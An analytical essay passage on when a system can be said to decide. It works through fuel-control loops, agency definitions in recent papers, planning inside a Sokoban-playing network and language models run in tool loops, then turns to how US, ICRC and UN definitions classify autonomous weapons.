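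There are also criteria other than usefulness. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, propose checking whether a system's internal states change in a way consistent with holding beliefs about hidden facts, updating them and acting on them as well as possible. An observer can do this in principle, but only with a model of the internal states. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, work with inputs and outputs, and attribute to a system states that combine something like belief with something like desire. Both papers define precisely what it would mean to interpret a system as an agent, and neither claims that the interpretation must be the only one.

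In some cases, no observation of normal behaviour could distinguish an agent from a device. Suppose one program reaches the balloons by working out where each move would lead and comparing the results. Another looks up each move in a table that a programmer made by running the first program in advance, with 400 entries to cover a grid of 100 squares and four goals. Only the first program makes decisions in the strong sense, but the two behave identically, so Orseau and colleagues' formula gives them the same probability of being an agent.

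An experimenter could tell the two programs apart by adding a wall. The first would find a way round, while the second would keep trying to move through it. The programmer could then add entries for that wall to the table, but preparing for every such experiment soon becomes impossible. If there are 40 places where a wall might or might not stand, there are about 1.1 trillion possible layouts, and the table would need some 440 trillion entries. So a system that copes with many changes nobody prepared it for is very unlikely to be using such a table. Someone would still have to look inside it to find out whether it compares options, because a short rule, such as following the left-hand wall, can also cope with many new layouts.

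## What must happen inside a system for it to decide?

Brains and machines both process inputs, though people often argue that a machine doesn't decide because that is all it does. A brain takes in light, sound and chemical signals and produces movements that depend on the present input and on traces of earlier inputs. If these determine what a person does next, the person carries out an input-output mapping with a very long memory. If chance also plays a part, the mapping gives probabilities instead of a single output.

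*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent as a policy that maps a history and a goal to an action, and notes that any policy can take this form. A shopper with a list fits the definition, and so does the engine's fuel loop, whose history is a series of lean and rich readings and whose goal never changes. Since both fit, the definition can't show that one of them decides and the other doesn't.

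Two systems can turn the same input into the same output by different steps. One calculator could find 7 × 8 by looking it up in a table and another by adding eight sevens. Someone who says that a mine "only" processes its input may therefore mean that no step between the pressure and the explosion counts as deciding. That may well be right, but they then have to say which steps would count.

Adding some randomness to a system wouldn't make it able to decide. Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, allow an agent's deliberation to be either deterministic or partly random. They rule out only entirely random deliberation, which would be useless to anything with a goal.

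### Three ways to control the fuel

An engine can use the fixed rule, which adds or removes 0.5% at a time, or combine that rule with a learned long-term trim. A model predictive controller instead uses a model of the engine and a formula that scores how bad each result would be. At each step it lists several sequences of fuel changes, predicts the result of each and picks the one with the lowest score. It then makes only the first change in that sequence, takes a new measurement and starts again.

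Here is one step with small numbers. Let *s* be the fuel shortfall, as a percentage of what the air needs, so that a positive *s* means a lean mixture. Suppose that a wide-range sensor measures it, and ignore the transport delay. The controller can change its correction by *u*, which is +0.5, 0 or −0.5 percentage points. Its model of the engine is a subtraction:

$$s_{\text{next}} = s - u$$

It looks two steps ahead and calculates the cost as

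$$J = s_1^2 + s_2^2 + \tfrac12\left(u_1^2 + u_2^2\right)$$

The first two terms penalise a mixture that is out of balance. The last penalises changes in the fuel, which make the engine run less smoothly. Three possible changes at each of two steps give nine sequences. If the shortfall is now 1.0, they compare as follows:

| First change | Second change | Shortfall after one step | Shortfall after two steps | Cost |
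|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | +0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 |
| +0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| 0 | +0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.375 |
| +0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.500 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.000 |
| 0 | −0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 3.375 |
| −0.5 | +0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 3.500 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4.625 |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 6.500 |

Given the same lean mixture, the predictive controller and the fixed rule both add 0.5% more fuel, and the engine runs identically. But only the predictive controller has decided in the strong sense, because only it represented several options and compared their expected results.

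The two controllers sometimes act differently. If the shortfall is only 0.2, the fixed rule still adds 0.5% and leaves the mixture rich. The predictive controller does nothing, because doing nothing has a penalty of 0.08, while the lowest penalty for any sequence that begins by adding fuel is 0.305. They can also adjust the fuel in opposite directions. Suppose the shortfall is 0.4 when the driver lifts off the accelerator, and the model predicts that fuel evaporating from the walls of the intake will add 1% to the supply in both of the next two steps. The fixed rule adds fuel because the mixture is lean now, while the predictive controller removes 0.5% because its model predicts that the mixture will soon be rich.

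Without that kind of forecast, though, an engineer could compare the options in advance and write a program that applies the result. For this model and this cost formula, the predictive controller always adds 0.5% if the shortfall is above 0.3125, subtracts 0.5% if the surplus is above 0.3125, and otherwise does nothing. A program with those three rules would match the predictive controller at every step without predicting anything.

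If the engineer raises the weight on fuel changes from ½ to 2, the predictive controller starts leaving shortfalls of up to 0.5 uncorrected, with no further programming. Somebody would have to rewrite the three-line program to get the same behavior. So comparing options lets a system adjust to changes in anything its model and cost formula include.

Comparing options doesn't help with anything the controller's model leaves out. If somebody reverses the injectors' response, the predictive controller predicts that adding fuel will cut the shortfall from 1.0 to 0.5, but the shortfall rises to 1.5. The controller then compares nine sequences again using the same wrong model and adds more fuel, continuing until it reaches its limit, as the fixed rule does. It would therefore fail Kenton and colleagues' causal test even though it compares options, while the simple loop that reverses its own direction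 would pass without comparing any.

### What should count?

Adlam and colleagues wanted to know whether a purely quantum system could be an agent, so they needed a definition of agency that could apply to any physical system. They require an agent to build a world model, use it to evaluate the likely results of alternative actions, and reliably perform the action with the highest expected utility. They define a world model as an internal representation of the outside world that includes the agent's own place in it.

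In one example, a person is deciding whether to walk to campus or take the bus. The chance of rain is 0.8. Exercise is worth +5 and getting wet is worth −10, so walking is worth −5 if it rains and +5 if it doesn't. The expected utility of walking is 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 5 = −3, and the person should take the bus if its expected utility is higher.

Adlam and colleagues stress that this kind of deliberation requires copying, because the agent has to use the same information afresh for each option. The predictive fuel controller does this when it starts nine times from the shortfall of 1.0. Ordinary computers copy information easily, but no physical process can make a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state. This is one reason they conclude that a purely quantum system cannot be an agent.

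The fixed fuel rule fails their conditions because it predicts nothing. The learned trim carries some information about the engine, but the program never uses it to predict the effect of a different correction. The predictive controller seems to meet all three conditions, even though it represents its world as a single number and its own place in that world as the *u* it subtracts.

Even something as small as a subtraction may count as a world model, depending on the definition. Adlam and colleagues have human deliberation in mind, and they class a thermostat with the simple reflex agents that fall short of it, but their conditions don't set a minimum size for the model. Researchers also disagree on what a world model is. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the term "surprisingly ambiguous" and lists uses ranging from predictive models of dynamics to video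 generators. Richens and colleagues define a world model as an estimate, with limited error, of how probable each next state is given the current state and action. By that definition, the subtraction qualifies whenever it is roughly right.

A lookup table for a complex environment would be impossibly large, so Adlam and colleagues conclude that a system that chooses well in many circumstances must represent facts about the world, such as the fact that rain makes walking worse. But a short rule, like the three-line fuel program, can sometimes replace both the table and the representation of such facts. Their argument is more convincing for a person planning a day than for an engine, and they accept that tables can work in simple surroundings and that the distinction is one of degree.

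In *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, Eslami and Yu (2026) ask when a controller that alters itself will remain stable, so that disturbances die away instead of growing. They define agency as authority to change the control law while the system is running. On this view, a machine with a fixed control law has no agency, even if it is autonomous in the sense that it runs entirely unattended.

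The hierarchy has five levels. At Level 1 the control law is fixed. At Level 2 the system adapts its parameters, and at Level 3 it selects among ready-made controllers or tools. At Level 4 it changes how its parts are connected. At Level 5 it can revise its objectives and redesign its controller.

This reverses the verdict on the fuel controllers, because a car with a learned trim would have a little agency and the predictive controller would have none. The predictive controller seems to belong at Level 1 because its model, cost formula and list of possible changes stay the same, even though it compares nine futures at every step. The learned trim looks like Level 2. Eslami and Yu describe adaptation as parameters that evolve according to the information the system receives, and the trim changes in this way as it absorbs short-term corrections.

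As with Kagan and colleagues' hierarchy, however, the verdict changes if one calls the trim a memory. Eslami and Yu include memory in Level 2, but they also say that controlling it does not constitute agency.

The higher levels may also be easier to reach than they sound. In one of their simulations, Eslami and Yu treat switching between two controllers as Level 3 behaviour, even though the switch depends only on whether one number crosses a threshold. An engine computer that switches to closed loop once its oxygen sensor is hot does something similar, so it could count as Level 3, or as Level 1, which allows switching by a predefined rule.

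The hierarchy is more useful for the problem it was built to solve. Suppose a controller both adapts its parameters and switches between modes. Eslami and Yu prove that, under certain assumptions, it stays stable if the average time between switches satisfies

$$\tau_a > \frac{\ln \nu}{\gamma - L_\theta\,\rho}$$

Here *γ* is the rate at which each mode on its own would shrink a disturbance, *ν* limits how much the measure of the disturbance can jump at a switch, and *L*<sub>θ</sub>*ρ* is the amount by which adaptation slows the shrinking. In the paper's example without adaptation, the formula gives a minimum of 1.30 seconds between switches, and the simulated system became stable at about 1.2 seconds. If adaptation slowed the shrinking by half, the minimum would double to 2.6 seconds, so a system that adapts faster must switch less often. An engineer can use the formula to see how a loop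 that alters itself can become unstable, whether or not the loop decides anything.

Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, is concerned with personal assistants that act without waiting for an instruction. He requires five elements, each of which an agent must have at least in part:

- standing intent, meaning commitments that persist;
- perception of the situation;
- appraisal of how much the situation matters;
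- selection of behaviour within limits;
- feedback that leads to revision.

A thermostat has some of these, because its set-point gives it a task and it senses the effect of its own switching. It falls below the minimum because it has no appraisal. For Ferreira, appraisal must draw on something beyond the current input, such as the expected consequences of a possible action, and weigh how much those consequences matter instead of testing a fixed rule. The thermostat only compares a temperature with a stored number. Ferreira calls it a "delegated system", which carries out a task for somebody without being an agent.

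The fixed fuel rule falls short for the same reason. The learned trim adds some revision, since past results change how the engine behaves next time, but it adds no appraisal. The predictive controller might just pass, because it estimates the consequences of each possible change and puts a number on how bad they would be. It can also refrain from acting, which Ferreira regards as an important part of agency. When the shortfall is 0.2, it leaves the fuel unchanged because it calculates that a change would be worse. Ferreira presumably did not intend to include fuel controllers, but it is hard to see which of his five elements would exclude this one.

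| Account | Fixed rule | Learned trim | Predictive controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adlam and colleagues | not an agent | not an agent | agent, on a very small scale |
| Eslami and Yu | no agency | some agency, if the trim is a parameter | no agency |
| Ferreira | not an agent | not an agent | possibly an agent |

These verdicts conflict partly because the accounts serve different purposes. Eslami and Yu measure how much of itself a controller can alter, but a system could alter much of itself without ever choosing between options. Comparing options seems the better criterion for deciding, because it is closest to what people mean when they say that somebody decided to take the bus.

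### Planning inside a fixed network

An engineer can read the predictive controller's program and find where it compares the nine sequences, but no one can find such a comparison simply by reading a trained neural network, because the network consists of numerical weights. These weights usually stay fixed after training, and the network may look like just a complicated mapping from inputs to outputs.

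*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) looks for planning inside a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The paper's version has four boxes on an 8-by-8 grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push may make the puzzle unsolvable. The network learned from rewards over 250 million moves. It is "model-free", meaning its designers gave it no explicit model of the game and no search procedure. It does have a memory, and it runs three rounds of internal computation before each move.

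Bush and colleagues say that a system plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences and is influenced by them when it acts. They first looked for plans in the network, each layer of which holds 32 numbers for each square of the board. They trained simple classifiers to predict from those numbers whether and from which direction the player would later step onto a square, or whether and in which direction it would push a box off that square. These classifiers did far better than similar ones that were given only the board. Together, the predictions for all the squares usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

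Next they watched the routes develop. Some grew forward from a box and others backward from a target, often several at once. In some puzzles the network began with a short route that wouldn't work, then replaced it with a longer one that would. When the researchers made the player stand still for its first five moves, which gave the network 15 extra rounds of computation, the decoded plans became steadily better predictions of its later moves.

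Finally, they altered the plans. They built puzzles with a short solution and a long one, then changed the network's internal numbers to indicate that the player would never use the short route. The player then took the longer path in 90 to 99% of cases, depending on the layer, and pushed a box the longer way in 56 to 81%. Changes of similar size in random directions worked in only 4 to 34% of cases, though those results varied widely.

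The alterations are good evidence that the plans influence the moves. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker, because it consists mainly of examples in which the network replaced a bad route with a better one. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in another kind of network and in a simplified version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether networks in general learn to plan. Still, their results make it hard to argue that fixed weights prevent a network from deciding. The predictive fuel controller also has fixed instructions, and it compares options by following them, though nobody wrote such instructions for the Sokoban network.

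The evidence about language models that Bush and colleagues discuss is less direct. They point to DeepSeek-R1, a model trained largely by reward, which sometimes corrects itself partway through its written reasoning. They note that most evidence of reasoning in neural networks is, like this, evidence from behaviour. One exception they mention is a 2024 study that worked out the algorithm inside a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. That network had learned only a simple symbolic task.

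Richens and colleagues ask what a capable system must contain, whatever its design. They consider a system that can pursue many different goals, some with several stages, and prove that anyone who could see what it would do for each goal could work out how its surroundings behave.

In a simplified example, pressing a button turns on a light with some unknown probability. Someone asks the system to press the button 100 times and lets it choose between two goals, having the light come on more than *k* times or having it come on *k* times or fewer. Its first move must show which goal it has chosen. If it chooses "more than *k*" whenever *k* is 69 or less and switches at 70, the light probably comes on about 70% of the time. The system's choices reveal the probability even if nobody can find it stored inside the system.

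Let *P* be the true probability that an action leads to a particular next state, and *P̂* the estimate that an observer can extract. Suppose that the system achieves every goal of up to *n* stages at least 1 − *δ* times as often as the best possible system would. The error is then at most

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For *P* = 0.5, *δ* = 0.1 and *n* = 101, the error is at most about 0.07. For a much less reliable system, with *δ* = 0.9, the error could be as high as 0.22, but if the system can handle goals with 10,001 stages, the limit falls to about 0.02. So even a system that often fails must have learned an accurate model of its surroundings if it has some consistent success at very long tasks.

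The proof assumes that the surroundings have a finite number of states, that the system observes them fully, that every state can be reached from every other, and that the probabilities never change. Few real environments meet these conditions, and an engine doesn't, because its behaviour changes as it wears out. Richens and colleagues tested a version of the method in a random artificial world with 20 states and 5 actions. Their trained systems failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's conditions, but the average error in the extracted model still shrank as the systems learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to surroundings that a system observes only in part, and to less general systems.

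None of this implies that the fuel loop contains a model of the engine. The loop has one goal and responds only to the latest reading. Richens and colleagues prove that a system pursuing only immediate results can do so perfectly without revealing anything about how its surroundings behave. People often take a 1970 theorem by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby to show that any good controller must be a model of what it controls. Richens and colleagues argue that it shows only that the controller's actions must follow a deterministic rule, which could be to do the same thing in every state.

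The 2025 theorem doesn't show that capable systems make decisions in the strong sense either. Richens and colleagues state that it proves a world model is encoded in the system's policy, not that the system uses the model to plan. An enormous table could list the best action for every history and every goal. An observer could extract a world model from the table by the same method, although looking up an entry involves no comparison of alternatives. Adlam and colleagues cite the theorem to support the view that agents must predict and compare as they act. The theorem supports their first condition, that an agent has a world model, but not their second, that it uses the model to evaluate alternatives.

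### Acting and displaying

Suppose somebody puts a thermostat's program on a web page. A visitor types in the room's current temperature and the temperature they want, and the page displays "heater on" or "heater off". The page makes the same comparison as the thermostat on the wall, but hardly anyone would say it is trying to keep the room warm. If the visitor closes the browser and the room gets cold, the page does nothing about it.

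A navigation app compares many routes and picks the quickest, yet people think of it as a tool because all it does is draw a line on a map. If the same search runs inside a driverless taxi, the taxi drives the route. A system can therefore compare options without acting on the world. It can also act without comparing options, as a thermostat does, or do neither, like a web page.

Adlam and colleagues require an agent to perform the action it selects, so the app would fail their third condition. The requirement seems reasonable for agency but too strict for deciding. A driver who chooses the coast road and then finds that the car won't start has still decided to take it. It seems better to say that the app decides on a route, in the strong sense, even though someone else drives. This leaves open what a person adds by accepting the app's suggestion.

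Language models make this distinction important in practice because people run the same model in both ways. A language model takes in text and repeatedly predicts what should come next. If a mechanic asks one what might cause a fault code for a lean mixture, it may list an air leak, clogged injectors and a stuck sensor, and then stop, much like the web page.

Now suppose a surrounding program gives the model tools to read the car's stored codes, command extra fuel and check the sensors, and adds each result to the text the model receives next. The model could then command extra fuel for a few seconds and check whether the front sensor's reading turned rich. If the rear reading changed and the front one didn't, the model would have evidence that the front sensor was faulty. The model's weights are the same as before, but it now works in a closed loop because its actions affect what it reads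 next.

Ferreira classifies chatbots, chat assistants and coding agents separately. He places a chatbot with no lasting memory below his minimum because it relies only on the text in front of it, even when it refuses a request or asks for clarification. A chat assistant that remembers earlier conversations and weighs what a tool would do before using it just meets the minimum. A coding agent meets it more easily because it keeps acting, observing and revising until its task is complete or something stops it. These are his own judgements about types of system, and he reports no experiments, but he is surely right that the model alone doesn't determine whether a system meets the minimum. In Eslami and Yu's terms, too, a model with fixed weights might rise from Level 2 to Level 3 when the surrounding program lets it choose its tools, and to Level 5 if the program lets it revise its goals.

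Running a model in a loop doesn't by itself make it compare options. A model could respond a thousand times without comparing anything, or compare several options before giving a single answer. Many models do write out possible actions and their likely results before choosing one. But the written comparison may not settle the choice, since a model could arrive at an action in some other way and produce reasons to go with it. The Sokoban experiment suggests checking this by editing the written plan to favour a different action and seeing whether the model takes that action. If the model does the same thing however the plan is edited, something other than the written comparison is settling the choice, and researchers would have to look for it inside the network.

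## When does a weapon select its own target?

Armed forces and diplomats classify a weapon by which parts of an attack a person carries out. They seldom consider whether the weapon compares options, so one no more complicated than the fixed fuel rule can count as autonomous, while a drone that runs a neural network may not.

### The steps of an attack

In any attack, a person or machine has to find an object, identify it, select it as the target, authorise the use of force, guide a weapon to it and strike. Military writers call this sequence the kill chain and divide it in various ways. A soldier who sees an enemy tank and fires a rocket at it carries out almost the whole sequence alone, under an authorisation that a superior gave earlier. Sensors and software allow the steps to be divided among different people and machines.

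The order of target selection and authorisation can also change. An air force usually selects a bridge before a commander authorises the attack on it. With a minefield, the authorisation comes first. A commander may approve the minefield in March, when nobody can know which truck might drive into it in June.

As a rough test, a person selected the target if, when they last had control of the weapon, they could have pointed to the thing it was going to hit. Choosing a kind of target isn't enough. Someone who lays an anti-vehicle mine chooses heavy vehicles in general, but the mine's trigger determines which one it destroys.

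### Steering towards a chosen target

A pilot who fires a heat-seeking missile at another aircraft has usually already found, identified and selected it. The missile only has to steer itself to the target, using feedback.

Sailors know that two ships will collide if each keeps seeing the other in the same direction while the distance shrinks. Many homing missiles use the same fact. The seeker, a sensor in the missile's nose, measures how fast the direction to the target is turning. If the direction is steady, the missile is on course to hit. If it is turning, the missile accelerates sideways to stop the turning:

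$$a = N\,V\,\omega$$

Here *a* is the sideways acceleration, *V* is the closing speed of the missile and the target, *ω* is how fast the direction turns, in radians per second, and *N* is a constant that engineers usually set between 3 and 5. They call the rule proportional navigation.

Suppose *N* is 4, the closing speed is 1,000 metres a second and impact is 10 seconds away. If the direction to the target is turning at 0.01 radians (a little over half a degree) a second, the missile accelerates sideways at 40 metres per second squared, about four times gravity. If the target flies straight on and the missile responds at once, the turning rate then falls in proportion to the square of the time left. With 5 seconds to go, the rate is 0.0025 radians a second and the acceleration is 10 metres per second squared. With 2.5 seconds to go, the rate is about 0.0006 and the acceleration about 2.5.

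The missile works like the fuel loop. Its set-point is zero turning, and it measures the error and acts to shrink it without comparing alternatives. It also shares the fuel loop's weakness, because it regulates a sensor's reading even when that reading comes from the wrong source. If the enemy pilot drops a flare that looks hotter than the engine, the missile may steer at the flare as accurately as it would have steered at the aircraft the attacking pilot chose.

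### From the landmine to the V2U

A weapon can have the ability to steer without the ability to select its target, or the reverse. A landmine has no steering, but its trigger determines which person or vehicle it hits. A missile may steer very precisely towards a target that was chosen for it.

The people who lay a mine specify where it goes, when it is armed and how much pressure will set it off, but the victim and the time of the explosion are determined only when someone steps on it. Everyone agrees on these facts, but people disagree about whether a spring that gives way under a foot "selects" anything.

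Horowitz (2025), who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the American policy on autonomous weapons, explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that an operator normally controls the Phalanx ship gun directly, but can switch on an automatic mode when more threats arrive than a person can track. A missile that flies at 300 metres a second covers the last 3 kilometres in ten seconds, so if four arrive together, an operator has two and a half seconds for each. In automatic mode, the operator specifies that the gun should defend this ship now against whatever approaches in a threatening way, and the gun selects which objects to shoot, in what order and when.

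The Israeli Harpy, a drone that dives into enemy radar transmitters, selects its target like a mine and steers toward it like a missile. Its users send it to an area where they expect radars of a certain kind, and the drone selects which one to hit. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, an article in the online law and security journal Just Security, traces this ability to the early 1990s and calls the Harpy "arguably" autonomous under the American definition. The task needs no artificial intelligence, since a receiver can detect a radar's signal and compare it with stored patterns. The signal carries no information about the radar's surroundings, such as whether it is next to a clinic.

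The facts of the three most recent cases are uncertain. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council described the Libyan government's use of the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone, in the country's civil war. According to Just Security, the drones identified supply convoys and retreating fighters and attacked them without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones were fully autonomous. The manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says that a human operator is meant to carry out the drone's strike missions in full.

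Whether the drone selected its own target depends on whether an operator had already picked out a particular truck when the data link ended, or the drone searched for one itself. The missing link would show only that nobody could intervene late in the attack, and a heat-seeking missile needs no link after launch either.

In Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, Ukraine used quadcopter drones to strike airfields deep inside Russia. Just Security reports that operators selected the final groups of targets by hand on their screens. If a drone lost its radio signal, it could adjust its own flight path, identify and prioritise targets by computer vision, and detonate on impact. The operators therefore chose at least the group, but it is less clear whether they or the software chose which bomber in the group each drone hit, and this may have varied from drone to drone.

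The strongest claim concerns the V2U, a loitering munition that Russia deployed in February 2025. Ukrainian intelligence called it autonomous, and it can reportedly perceive, select and engage targets without an operator after launch. If that is right, the people who launch it specify only an area and some kinds of target. But the description comes from Russia's enemy, and it concerns what the drone can do. A recovered wreck might contain a camera, a processor and vehicle-recognition software, but it would be harder to tell from the wreck whether someone had chosen the target before that flight.

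In November 2026, activists told the Associated Press that armed drones able to strike independently had already appeared in some conflicts, but not on a large scale (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

### What the American definitions turn on

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the first version, comments on the second in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023). The directive distinguishes three kinds of weapon:

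- an autonomous weapon system, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator";
- an operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is one that lets operators step in and stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable;
- a semi-autonomous weapon system is one that, by design, engages only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

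Supervised weapons are a kind of autonomous weapon. Phalanx, for example, counts as autonomous even though an operator can stop it, because it fires if the operator does nothing.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that these definitions rest mainly on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, not on the weapon's sophistication. The 1990s Harpy therefore probably counts as autonomous, while the Spiderweb drones, with their computer vision, probably count as semi-autonomous. As long as an operator selects the targets, a semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify possible targets, prioritize the selected ones, time its own shot and home in.

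A landmine also fits the wording of the first definition, if reacting to a set pressure counts as selecting a target. The directive excludes mines by name, along with unguided munitions, unarmed vehicles and cyber weapons, but this doesn't prove that its drafters thought of mines as autonomous.

The operator's role can depend on circumstances outside the weapon. The semi-autonomous category includes missiles that lock on to a target only after launch, provided that the crew's procedures maximise the chance that the seeker will find only what the operator selected. Suppose an operator fires such a missile at a warship moving at 30 knots, and the flight takes five minutes. By then the ship could be anywhere within 4.6 kilometres of its last known position, so the seeker has to cover a circle of about 67 square kilometres. If other ships are scattered at random, with an average of one per 200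 square kilometres, there is a 29% chance that at least one of them is inside the circle. With an average of one per 20,000 square kilometres, the chance is about a third of 1%. The same missile with the same software is therefore a good way to hit a chosen ship on the emptier water, but may end up choosing between ships on the busier water.

Policy can also move a weapon between categories. Just Security discusses the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can reportedly carry out a whole mission under an operator's supervision. But Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator must make the final decision on whether to engage. A drone that waits for that decision is semi-autonomous in use, even if its software can do more.

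A weapon's category affects how it is reviewed. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before the military fields them. Semi-autonomous weapons don't need this review unless they also have a mode in which they are meant to work autonomously. Supervised weapons, such as Phalanx, that defend bases, ships or vehicles against objects such as missiles and aircraft are also exempt. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

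It is hard to know how much difference the review has made. According to the campaigning organisation Human Rights Watch, a Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019, seven years after the first directive, that no weapon had yet needed to go through it. In 2023 an official declined to tell campaigners whether any had done so since.

### A formation that scatters

The 2023 revision added a definition of "specific target group", which Scharre considers its most important clarification. The term means a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks or flight of aircraft. A general class of targets or a type, such as one model of tank, doesn't qualify.

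Just Security tests the definition with an example. Reconnaissance aircraft spot a formation of enemy tanks. Twenty minutes later a brigade's swarm of drones arrives to strike it, but the tanks have split up to look for cover. May the drones search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation?

The original selection can quickly stop determining which tanks are hit. As a hypothetical example, suppose the tanks scatter at once and drive at up to 30 kilometres an hour. After 20 minutes, each could be anywhere within 10 kilometres, an area of 314 square kilometres. Suppose this area contains ten tanks from the formation and five others of the same model. If the drones can recognise the model but not the individual tank, and strike ten of the fifteen at random, they will hit an average of 3.3 tanks that nobody selected. The chance that all ten come from the original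 formation is 1 in 3,003.

The drones have no way of using the operator's selection. One can argue that they are still semi-autonomous, because the operator did select a discrete group and a tank doesn't leave it by driving behind a hill. All fifteen may be lawful targets anyway. But the drones can only search for a tank of this model inside this circle, and the directive rules out a model of tank as a specific target group. Limiting the search to a circle makes the class smaller but doesn't turn it into a group that somebody picked.

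The answer would be different if a reconnaissance drone had kept each tank in view throughout and sent its position to the swarm. An operator could then still identify every tank the drones were about to hit. The answer depends on whether the information that singled out those tanks still guides the weapons when they arrive.

The directive partly addresses this problem by requiring a weapon to complete its engagements within a time and area that match the intentions of its commander and operator, or else stop or get further input from the operator. A swarm with a working radio link could send back pictures and wait for that input. If jamming had cut the link, the swarm would have to give up the attack, although militaries want autonomous drones partly because they can continue without a link. A commander could also avoid the problem by stating a broader intention at the start, such as destroying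 any enemy tank in the area for the next hour. But then nobody has selected a specific group, and the swarm is operating as an autonomous weapon.

Just Security considers it unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible if the swarm later broke the laws of war, and urges the Pentagon to clarify how tightly bounded a group has to be.

### The loop that the directive doesn't require

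Directive 3000.09 does not require a human to be "in the loop" before a weapon uses force, though officials and commentators often refer to such an American rule. Horowitz confirms that the phrase doesn't appear in the directive and that its drafters left it out on purpose. The directive also doesn't ban any autonomous weapons, and Horowitz rejects the belief that it does.

A person is "in the loop" if the weapon can engage only targets they have selected, "on the loop" if they can watch the weapon and halt it, and "out of the loop" if they can do neither. These arrangements correspond roughly to semi-autonomous, supervised and other autonomous weapons, and the directive allows all three. The term "loop" here doesn't refer to the feedback loop of control engineering.

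The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, because the right level differs between weapons, settings and even functions of one weapon. Human judgment here means that people take part in deciding how, when, where and why the military will use a weapon, not that they control it manually.

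Horowitz gives the example of a future air-to-air missile that has no communications, so nobody can overrule it after launch. A commander authorises the use of force and an operator launches the missile, which then turns on its seeker, looks for a target with computer vision and attacks what it identifies. He thinks it differs from today's radar-guided missiles only in having a more capable seeker, and he considers the human judgment sufficient because accountable people still authorise the force and fire the weapon.

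It may matter more whether the pilot has chosen a particular aircraft before firing. If the pilot has one on the radar and the smarter seeker helps the missile stay on it, little has changed. If the pilot fires into an area where enemy aircraft are expected, the missile determines which one it hits. The commander has made a decision in the institutional sense in both cases, but a person has chosen the aircraft only in the first.

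Horowitz would prefer to drop the language of loops because it suggests constant supervision that even ordinary weapons don't have. He is right that requiring constant control would rule out many weapons armies already use, such as artillery shells, which nobody supervises in flight. Human Rights Watch objects that neither version of the directive explains what level of judgment is appropriate or who determines it. It favours the term "meaningful human control", arguing that control includes the physical act of preventing harm as well as the mental judgment. The US government has consistently opposed that term.

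The directive's limits on time and area give "appropriate judgment" some meaning, although the directive doesn't specify a number of hours or square kilometres. The time limit dates from 2012 and the area limit from 2023. Scharre takes them to mean that the Pentagon can't field an autonomous weapon that is free to roam indefinitely.

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States explicitly committed to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. Horowitz thinks this wording makes sense for nuclear weapons because they are so destructive.

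### The Red Cross and United Nations definitions

There is no internationally agreed definition of an autonomous weapon. The ICRC's definition, like the American one, describes a weapon that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. It also specifies that the weapon is triggered when sensor readings match a target profile, without the user choosing the specific target, and it doesn't exclude mines.

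In the UN talks, governments have worked from a draft that the chair of their expert group revises after each round. The 2025 version characterised a lethal autonomous weapon as an integrated combination of weapons and technological components that can identify and/or select a target, and engage it, without a human user intervening in those tasks. Because of the "or", this wording might cover a drone that recognises and strikes a bomber on its own after an operator has selected the group the bomber belongs to, since the drone has identified and engaged a target even if it selected nothing.

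Applied to the weapons above, the three definitions would probably give these results, though governments might dispute several of them:

| Weapon | US directive | ICRC | UN draft of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine | fits the wording, but excluded by name | autonomous | seems to fit |
| Missile locked on before launch | semi-autonomous | not autonomous | not covered |
| Phalanx in automatic mode | supervised autonomous | autonomous | covered, if a gun that shoots at missiles counts as lethal |
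| Harpy | autonomous | autonomous | covered |
| Kargu-2 in Libya | depends on who selected the targets | depends on who selected the targets | may be covered either way |
| Spiderweb drones | semi-autonomous | depends on who chose each aircraft | possibly covered |
| V2U | autonomous, if reports are right | autonomous, if reports are right | covered, if reports are right |

The definitions agree about the Harpy and largely about Phalanx, the two weapons that clearly pick particular targets out of whatever they detect. They disagree about cases where a person chooses a group of targets and software chooses among them. Such software is spreading, so a treaty's effect could depend heavily on a few words in its definition.

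### Anthropic, the Pentagon and the review

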